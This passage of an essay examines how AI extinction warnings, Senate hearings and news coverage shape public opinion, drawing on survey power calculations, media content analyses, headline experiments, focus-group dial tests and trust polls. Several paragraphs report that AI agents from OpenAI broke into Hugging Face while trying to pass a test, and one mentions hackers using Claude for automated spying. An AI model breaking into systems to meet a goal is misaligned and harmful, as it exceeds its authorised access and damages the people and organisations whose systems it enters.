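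Even so, the design produces too many false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports over 45 million placebo tests, which have no real event to detect, on surveys from 40 countries. The usual methods found a significant effect more than twice as often as the expected 5 per cent, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and opinion was already drifting. Frese (2024), in *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer*, collected 1,095 published estimates. He concluded that most of the significant ones would hold up if repeated, but that many insignificant results had probably never been published.

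The unexpected-event design suits hearings badly because people know about them in advance. Senate committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, and reporters seem to have had some of Altman's 2023 remarks before he spoke. Resignations and disclosures of break-ins usually come without notice. No published study appears to have used this design, or any design with a comparison group, to measure how a hearing on AI affected public opinion.

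### How many interviews it takes

A survey may also be too small to detect the effect. The smallest difference that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the share giving an answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers interviewed before and after the event. The 2.8 is the 1.96 of the usual significance test plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance. With p at one half, 1,300 interviews split evenly can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, and 20,000 can detect about 2.

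| Interviews before and after | Smallest reliable difference | With Annenberg's design effect of 1.67 | Change needed among those who heard, if one in four did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 and 650 | 7.8 points | 10.0 points | 31 points |
| 1,170 and 130 | 12.9 points | 16.7 points | 52 points |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points | 8 points |

The last column, which assumes equal weights, shows what happens when most people miss the news. Everyone interviewed after the event counts as exposed, so people who never heard of it dilute the measured effect. If only a quarter of adults noticed a hearing, a survey of 1,300 could detect its effect only if the hearing changed the answers of about three in ten of those who noticed, all in the same direction.

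Most existing surveys that were under way when an AI event happened fall short for this reason. Annenberg questioned 668 people in July 2026, but Hugging Face announced its break-in only four days before those interviews ended. The Dutch panel's March–April wave may have been running when the pause letter came out, but it included only 1,083 people. Jones plans to keep his survey running until at least June 2027, so it covers the warnings of September 2026, but its numbers are also small.

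The survey that Anthropic commissioned ran from 1 November to 11 December 2025. On 13 November, the company announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign. If interviews were spread evenly over the period, about 15,000 people answered before the announcement and 37,000 after it. Those samples would be large enough to detect a difference as small as about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat larger after weighting. Anyone with the interview dates could compare the two groups, although the order in which YouGov recruited people might undermine the assumption that interview timing was random.

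### Whether an effect lasts

A survey that continues for weeks after an event gives an early indication of whether the event's effect lasts. In the French survey, the rise in satisfaction with the government did not weaken significantly during the remaining interviews. To follow an effect for months, researchers would have to question the same people again. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores how to combine the design with panel data.

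Suppose a company's disclosure falls in the middle of a survey, and people interviewed after it are 4 points more concerned than people interviewed before it. Three months later the pollster questions everyone again. By then both groups will have had time to hear the news, so they should give similar answers whether or not the effect lasted. Concern will have risen by 4 points in the group first interviewed before the disclosure if the effect lasted, or fallen by 4 points in the other group if it faded.

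If other news lowered everyone's concern by 4 points over the same three months, a lasting effect would look exactly like one that had faded. A convincing follow-up therefore needs a separate estimate of that change, perhaps from a long-running survey series or a question about another threat.

If Annenberg's r of about 0.4 applies, a pollster would have to re-interview about 1,500 members of the later half to tell whether the effect had vanished or lasted in full, and about 5,900 to tell whether it had halved or lasted in full.

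## News coverage and public attention

How much a warning can change public opinion depends on how many people hear about it and what they hear. To study news coverage, researchers collect many articles and sort them by fixed rules, a method called content analysis. They use searches, page views and surveys to estimate roughly how much of the coverage people noticed.

### How much of the news concerned danger

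*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The articles were published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, and ChatGPT was released midway through that period. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

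The researchers used software to label the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. For a sentence containing "warn", for example, the software applied the label "Warning" and identified who was warning and about what. The "Warning" label became about three times as common relative to other labels. The share of articles with any language of danger rose much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

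Multiplying the shares by the monthly totals gives about 50 articles a month with such language before ChatGPT and 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317. About four-fifths of the increase therefore came from growth in AI news overall, and the rest from the rise in the share.

Two coders then read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other coder's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, cheating and abuse. The share about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Altman's remark to the Senate that the technology could go "quite wrong" was consistent with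 what people were already reading.

The collection of articles ends the day after the extinction statement, so it covers the hearing, but the study compares one half-year with another and can't show how much coverage the hearing added. No published content analysis appears to have separated the hearing's share from the rest of that spring's coverage. The articles also came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages, so the study could somewhat overstate the growth in coverage.

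Extinction took up a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) collected 42,853 articles from news sites in 27 countries and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise and classify the harms they described. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 of them. An article could fall into several categories of harm.

| Harm described | Share of the 16,312 articles |
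|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job loss | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Threats to humanity's existence, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

The 7.2 per cent comes to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles gathered. Even that may be too high. Two people who coded a sample of 1,060 harms agreed almost perfectly, but the model agreed with them much less, and in some categories more than a third of its labels differed from theirs. The researchers reported only categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases.

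Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the same model on 12,385 articles about AI's harms, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. This time the model agreed closely with the human coders. Of the American articles, 20 per cent covered "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", but this category is much broader than extinction risk and includes, for example, a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break.

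Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mainly about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote mainly about catastrophe and the loss of human control. In the 27-country collection, too, existential threats appeared in 9.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets' articles on harm and 6.8 per cent of left-leaning ones'. Conservatives were therefore probably a little more likely than liberals to read about extinction, which fits YouGov's finding that they were slightly more concerned about it in 2023. The difference in coverage doesn't help to explain why liberals' concern had risen so far above conservatives' by 2026. The American comparison is also rough, since right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 articles.

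*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) classed 66 per cent of articles as neutral in tone, 28 per cent as positive and 6 per cent as negative. Stories about business and new products were the most positive. Sanguinetti and Palomo, as described by Brauner and colleagues, looked only at newspaper headlines and found that negative feeling intensified after ChatGPT's launch, especially in the regional press. Both results could be true if fairly neutral articles carry frightening headlines, or if a few alarming stories have the headlines people remember.

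*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, compared AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. It found that the recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", with much uncertainty about where the technology would lead, rather than simple hype or alarm.

### Whether industry set the terms

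Companies had a large part in AI news long before Altman testified. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British press that tied nearly 60 per cent of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the people and organisations cited, almost twice as many as universities. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a finding that in Britain and the United States, the ten most-cited AI experts received 70 per cent of the media space given to such experts over 30 years. The articles they analysed themselves gave more room to statements and to people in positions of leadership, such as executives and lawmakers, after ChatGPT's release.

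Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the 2023 hearing "chummy" and contrasted it with lawmakers' clashes with the heads of Facebook and Google. She thought the hearing showed how well private events, such as a dinner with Altman, had worked. She also objected to executives' suggestion that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, because it moves accountability from elected officials to the companies that benefit. After the testimony, she told The New York Times that it was "such an irony" to hear concern about harm from people who were rushing the systems responsible for it into commercial use.

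West's main complaint was about who got to define the problem. Altman described the danger and proposed the agency that would deal with it, and several of the headlines quoted earlier led with his request for regulation. But one of the country's largest newspapers also published West's criticism.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whom Nielsen cites, objected instead that stories about extinction divert attention from present problems such as discrimination and inequality. The counts give little support to this as a claim about volume, since articles on existential threats were outnumbered nearly two to one by articles on discrimination and more than three to one by articles on economic harm. They do not settle the matter, because a content analysis treats a front-page story the same as a short item that hardly anyone opened. Environmental damage, one of the harms she thought neglected,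 did get very little space.

People who welcomed the executives' warnings reply that famous speakers can reach an audience that researchers cannot. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. More Americans had heard a lot about AI that August than the previous December, but most already saw it as a threat before Altman spoke. Much of that year's curiosity was about ChatGPT itself, whose article was the most read on English Wikipedia that year, according to Fortune (2023).

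Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, said in September 2026 that the message "never broke containment until now". *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, quoted him during the week of Coxon's resignation. If he was right, neither the Senate hearing nor the extinction statement had spread the idea much beyond people who already followed the subject.

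### The coverage of September 2026

By 14 September AI was the "consensus top story" on the evening news programmes of the three big American networks, according to Bonilla (2026), *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters. No content analysis of the month's coverage appears to exist yet, so the evidence consists of examples like this one, many collected by people who disliked it.

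A media column, Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), argued that reporters who cover everything from politics to war could hardly judge a threat on which the industry itself disagreed. The columnist did not think most journalists had become pessimists, but he thought the amount of coverage had fed a sense of looming crisis. Kasperson and colleagues had earlier named the volume of coverage as one of the things that make a risk seem larger.

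Other critics suspected a motive behind the coverage but disagreed about whose it was. Bonilla accused the networks of helping AI companies obtain rules that would protect them from competition. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, a blog post on the American press, blamed the tech industry for persuading journalists to "hyperventilate" and thought the coverage left out the real and possibly fatal dangers of rushing AI into use. He also accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had based their warnings on what AI might soon be able to do and whether people could control it, neither of which depends on whether it is aware.

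Allies of the Trump administration and the tech industry had another theory, that non-profit groups concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon to promote his exit and win regulation. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own and nobody could manufacture such a response. The companies and the non-profits can't both have secretly run the same campaign unless they worked together, and the critics offered little evidence beyond past ties between the groups and the companies' staff.

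The European press was also divided. Kommersant's review of the world's newspapers, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, quoted a commentator in the German magazine Der Spiegel who would have dismissed the warnings as "PR through fear" six months earlier, but had changed his mind after the hacking by groups of AI agents. The Times of London considered warnings from very rich men plainly self-interested, but accepted that researchers understand less and less of how their systems work.

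So the argument was partly about what the break-in at Hugging Face had shown. In a reader Q&A reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reporter said that the agents had only been doing what they were told, which was to pass a test. She thought that attributing intentions to them helped companies seeking favourable regulation. The Spiegel commentator saw the incident as evidence from outside the companies' publicity departments. The two views are closer than they look, since software that breaks the law to pass a test is dangerous whether or not it has intentions. But people who share the reporter's view will probably blame the company that set the test, while those who share the commentator's will be more inclined to fear the software.

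After two weeks of heavy coverage of the warning, one reader told the reporters that he still couldn't see how AI would kill him in practice, and that it all sounded "too wooly" to take seriously.

### How high attention rose

Coxon's resignation post on X received about 171 million views in under a week by X's own count, according to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*. The Wall Street Journal story reported record traffic to the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI, and Soares said his publisher had sold more copies of his book on one Wednesday than in a usual week. Searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose more than 5,000 per cent from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?*, which cited Google Trends.

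| Measure, September 2026 | Reported level or change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post on X (Kiến Thức) | About 171 million views | Displays of the post, including repeat views |
| Wikipedia article on existential risk (Hindustan Times) | More than 10 times the usual views | Page loads |
| Soares's book (Hindustan Times) | More than 7 times an average day's sales | Copies sold |
| "Will AI kill us all?" (Independent en Español) | Up more than 5,000% on August | Share of Google searches |
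| Reuters/Ipsos poll | 69% | Adults who said they had followed the news |

These numbers aren't comparable because only the survey figure describes a known share of the public. The same person can see a post on X several times. If viewers saw Coxon's three times on average, it reached 57 million people worldwide, many of whom were not American and some of whom scrolled past without reading it.

Google Trends uses a sample of searches to estimate the share that contain a given phrase, then rescales the results so that the highest share in the chosen period equals 100. It does not publish the number of searches. A rise of 5,000 per cent means that a phrase became 51 times as common. A phrase that went from one search in 50 million to about one in a million would show that rise and still be rare. Google Trends labels a term "Breakout" when it grows by more than 5,000 per cent, usually because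 hardly anyone searched for it before, so a reported rise of 5,000 per cent may come from that label rather than an exact measurement.

The August baseline also matters. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, so a comparison of September with June might give a different number. Google also draws a fresh sample for many requests, so two people who look up an uncommon phrase on different days can get different results for the same dates.

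Wikipedia publishes counts of visits, but some of the visitors are bots. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* described a surge from Brazil that turned out to be bots disguised as people. After the Wikimedia Foundation improved its detection, it found that human visits were down by about 8 per cent. An error of that size could not produce a tenfold jump over a few days. The counts also miss anyone who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous and never opens the article.

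Attention can rise without concern, since a frightened parent, an amused sceptic and a student writing an essay could all type the same question into Google. The Independent also reported that searches for "what do you need to survive" had risen by 1,026 per cent, and searches for water purification tablets and foraging guides by more than 500 per cent. Part of the analysis came from Nibble, a company with a learning app to promote, and a historian who works with it suggested that rapid technical change makes people nostalgic for simpler lives. September is also the height of the Atlantic hurricane season, when some Americans buy water tablets for reasons unrelated to AI.

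The polls support this caution. Searches and page views multiplied, but the Quinnipiac University Poll found little change in whether people expected more harm or more good from AI. The Journal's interviews suggest one reason. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her and others thought she was "the weird friend", but all of them would count as having seen the warning.

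The people closest to the industry were not necessarily the most alarmed. Sean Byrnes, who coaches the heads of tech startups, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday. Although they had heard as much about Coxon as anyone, he found none who took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

How quickly attention fell is harder to establish, because the September figures cover the peak but not the weeks after it. After an earlier peak in 2018, AI coverage in leading English-language outlets declined until ChatGPT reversed the trend, according to a study by Nguyen and Hekman cited by Ryazanov and colleagues. The film-maker Daniel Roher told the Journal that his documentary on AI risk, released in March 2026, had made less impact than he expected. In September, friends and relatives started calling him about it. The same argument had drawn far less notice six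 months earlier, when there was no resignation or recent break-in to connect it to.

### Whether news changes views or follows them

Evidence on how news coverage relates to public attitudes is mixed. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites studies and polls in which public attitudes to new technology "mirror the news media's stance". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research that links following AI news to both more trust and more fear. In a Chinese survey by Cui and Wu, described by Brauner and colleagues, media use was associated only with seeing AI's advantages, possibly because the state controls the media and presents AI favourably. Media use had less influence on people who felt that AI mattered to their own lives.

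A correlation between reading AI news and worrying about AI can arise even if the news has no effect. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people worry about AI, that 60 per cent of them read about it because they worry, and that 40 per cent of the other 600 read the same news. Suppose also that the news changes nobody's mind. There would be 240 worried readers and 240 unworried ones, so 50 per cent of readers would be worried, compared with 160 of the 520 non-readers, or 31 per cent. A researcher would therefore find a gap of 19 percentage points.

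Editors can also follow their readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quoted Matthew Hutson's remark that people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news". If frightening stories about AI get more clicks, a newspaper will run more of them, and its coverage will come to resemble its readers' fears without having caused them. As with the Vietnam War in 1968, reporters and the public may also be reacting to the same event, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

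Surveying the same people repeatedly, as the 2023 Dutch panel did, helps show whether news reading or a change in views came first. But people choose their own newspapers, and those who read more may differ in other ways that affect how their views develop. To remove that problem, researchers have to randomly assign stories to readers.

Public fears only partly matched news coverage. Job loss was the most common worry in Anthropic's survey of late 2025, and economic harm was the most common type of harm in the 27-country collection, as agenda-setting would predict. Cognitive dependency ranked second among the fears in Anthropic's survey, but over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency together formed the least covered category in the six-country study, at about 9 per cent of articles. Coverage may have changed in the year between the last articles and the survey. But people can also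 notice dependency without news coverage, for example when their children use a chatbot for homework or when they no longer write their own emails.

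## Showing people warnings: experiments, audience surveys and focus groups

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Worried people can't choose to read the frightening text, so if the groups are large, any sizeable difference between the groups' answers comes from what they read.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract individual readers from the harms AI already does, as critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt complain. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in all.

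### What extinction headlines changed

They recruited all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The next, on 21 May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last, on 13 June, included 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the tone the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

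Participants in February then rated how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing", various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability", but later realised that it might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be. In May they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

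The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Asterisks in the table mark effects that were still significant after the adjustment.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | February | May | June |
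|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

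The headlines slightly raised readers' sense of what AI could do to humanity. A rise of 0.28 is what we would see if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest didn't move. The rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale looks even weaker, since a shift of 0.25 on the five-point scale corresponds to about 0.56 on the ten-point one. But the 95 per cent interval around the 0.31 runs from about zero to 0.6, which includes 0.56, so the two June results don't conflict.

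There was little sign that the extinction headlines distracted readers from AI's immediate harms. In February, they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harm by about two-thirds as much as they raised the fear of catastrophe. The one hint of distraction came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed significance after the adjustment. In the larger June sample, their rating was higher, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2 per cent of the scale. June participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read.

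The experiments provide less evidence about perceived likelihood. The effects on catastrophe that Hoes and Gilardi describe are all on perceived capability, not on how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years. Since the capability question is partly about likelihood, some of the rise may reflect higher perceived likelihood, but there is no way to tell how much.

Critics could be wrong that extinction warnings distract the public from documented harms but right that they distract policymakers, because a survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, while a senator with one hearing to schedule has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators'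 attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

### Other messages, and the other side of the argument

People can find a threat believable and still not want to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests on 1,063 people, in which the themes of jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

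This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result. People start with little concern about existential risk, so a headline has room to raise that concern, but the risk can still be a weak reason to call a congressman. The tests were also meant to find out how campaigners should talk about AI, and a theme that mobilises people isn't necessarily the one that best describes the danger.

The tone of a message matters as well as its theme. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about catastrophic AI risk. The fearful messages raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful messages increased support for regulation in general the most, apparently because they also convinced people that regulation could work. The most effective tone therefore depended on whether the experiment measured concern or support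 for regulation.

Most of these messages appeared without counterarguments, which is rare in public debate. The research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Those who saw no counterarguments were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3 per cent. The results also depended on whether people gave their estimate in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button, which makes small changes harder to measure.

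I would put more weight on the sign of these results than on their size.

 The arguments moved people by a point or so, and a reply was enough to turn the movement round.

### Who delivers the warning

*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment close to the ideal test, in which only the speaker varies. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults from an online panel received information about AI's risks from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI, depending on their group. The risk was visible for half of the groups and invisible for the other half. Participants rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after.

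The public dataset contains only the raw answers, with no analysis, and the experiment is small for its purpose. Each of the six sources had about 106 readers, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between scientists and AI companies only if it was at least about 0.38 standard deviations. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a typical figure, that is about 0.46 points, much larger than any effect Hoes and Gilardi found for the headlines themselves. Chinese adults may also judge governments and companies differently from Americans.

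The messenger may matter less than the theory suggests. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, positive and negative messages changed people's views of regulation and subsidies, but it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Scientists and journalists have little to gain or lose from such messages, so we can't infer from this result how people respond to a chief executive. No experiment appears to have tested how Americans respond to the same extinction warning when it is randomly attributed to an executive, an independent scientist, a departing employee or a politician.

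### Before and after, without a comparison group

Cheaper studies ask people for their views, show them something and ask again. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten early surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch residents recruited through Prolific. The researchers counted a media item as effective for anyone whose estimate of the likelihood of extinction rose afterwards. Between 26 and 64 per cent of participants raised their estimate, depending on the item.

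People seldom give the same number when asked twice. Suppose an article had no effect, 40 per cent of participants repeated their first answer, and the rest were equally likely to move up or down. Then 30 per cent would count as having gained awareness, which is more than for the weakest item in the study. The 64 per cent is harder to explain this way, but counting only the people who moved up will overstate any article's effect.

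Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the Harvard audience mentioned earlier, avoided this by counting movement in both directions. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

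About 180 people attended. The survey was answered by 129 of them beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent, which accounts for the rise from 50 to 70. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that the size of the change depended heavily on how much people had already heard.

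| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The result in the expert row comes from two people who changed their minds, so it can't show that the event reassured experts. The wider pattern is more reliable, and it is what we would expect if arguments persuade people mostly the first time they hear them. People with little familiarity also became much more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only afterwards, and people who have just heard a full account of a subject may decide that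 they had known little about it before.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent of them agreed with the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk before anyone spoke. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, though their question did not assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

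About half of the audience did not complete both surveys. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points rather than 6. The poll was anonymous, which should have limited answers meant to please the speaker, but Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper. He and Kestin acknowledged most of these weaknesses, and nothing suggests that they misreported the answers. Without a comparison group, though, there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from the event itself.

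### Dial tests of two scripts

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down to show how much they like what they are hearing, then discuss it. Engagious, a firm that runs such groups, tested messages about AI risk on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results.

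The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

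Events may persuade people where executives don't, but the August script differed in other ways too. Engagious replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes, or three weeks of news, could have made conservatives more receptive.

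The groups were also small. Engagious published neither group sizes nor dial scores, but focus groups usually have around ten people, so one group of each kind per round would make about 40 participants. Focus groups are also not a cross-section of the public. In Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigning, said that they have tended to leave out poor and rich people and to include too many white, middle-class and educated people.

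The memo names no sponsor, but it mainly recommends an order of argument for winning support for safety rules: jobs and children first, then the break-in, then catastrophe, and finally regulation. Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which promised benefits for health, food and the economy, and reported that its arguments were weak. Someone who favored rapid AI development might have written a stronger script.

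Participants in July supported all six proposed rules, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding is more believable because a campaigner might have hoped for a different one. If it holds more widely, public support for regulation does not depend on warnings of extinction, and conservatives who are unmoved by Amodei's warnings may still support an off switch.

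Studies with larger samples can also record people's own words. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April, and the firm transcribed and sorted the recordings. The firm did not prompt them with a script, so the method is better suited to finding out what people already think than to testing whether a warning changes it.

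### Whom the public trusts

Many other people shared the doubts about the executives that conservatives expressed in the July groups. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, 15 per cent trusted AI companies' decisions, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19 per cent for state and local government, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts.

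This distrust predates the latest warnings. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours regulating AI, lists a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Three months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so either his request won little trust or few people noticed it.

People can distrust a company and still believe its warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views. Similarly, people who don't trust a tobacco company to decide what goes into cigarettes will still believe it when it says that smoking kills. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll is consistent with this. According to The Straits Times, 73 per cent of its respondents worried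 that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

In Anthropic's survey, people trusted independent experts more than any other group, although most people did not trust them either. The term "independent experts" is also more flattering than "AI scientists". In a national probability sample, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. Scientists who warn about their own field might seem more prudent, but the Center's question did not test this.

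Politicians can't lend the warnings much authority. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67 per cent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Zaller's model relies on people taking cues from leaders they trust, but many Americans seem to have no such leader on AI.

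### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many commentators think that AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued that the danger can be real and the warning can still be advertising, whether or not anyone intends it, because investors who pay enormous sums want to own a very powerful technology. Richard Seymour argued from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the warnings are a sales pitch and that talk of extinction hides the damage AI is already doing. According to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, the September warnings came at a curious time, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

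People in the industry have made the accusation too. That spring, Amodei repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful to release widely. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman is a competitor and had himself signed the extinction statement three years earlier, so his remark is weak evidence either way.

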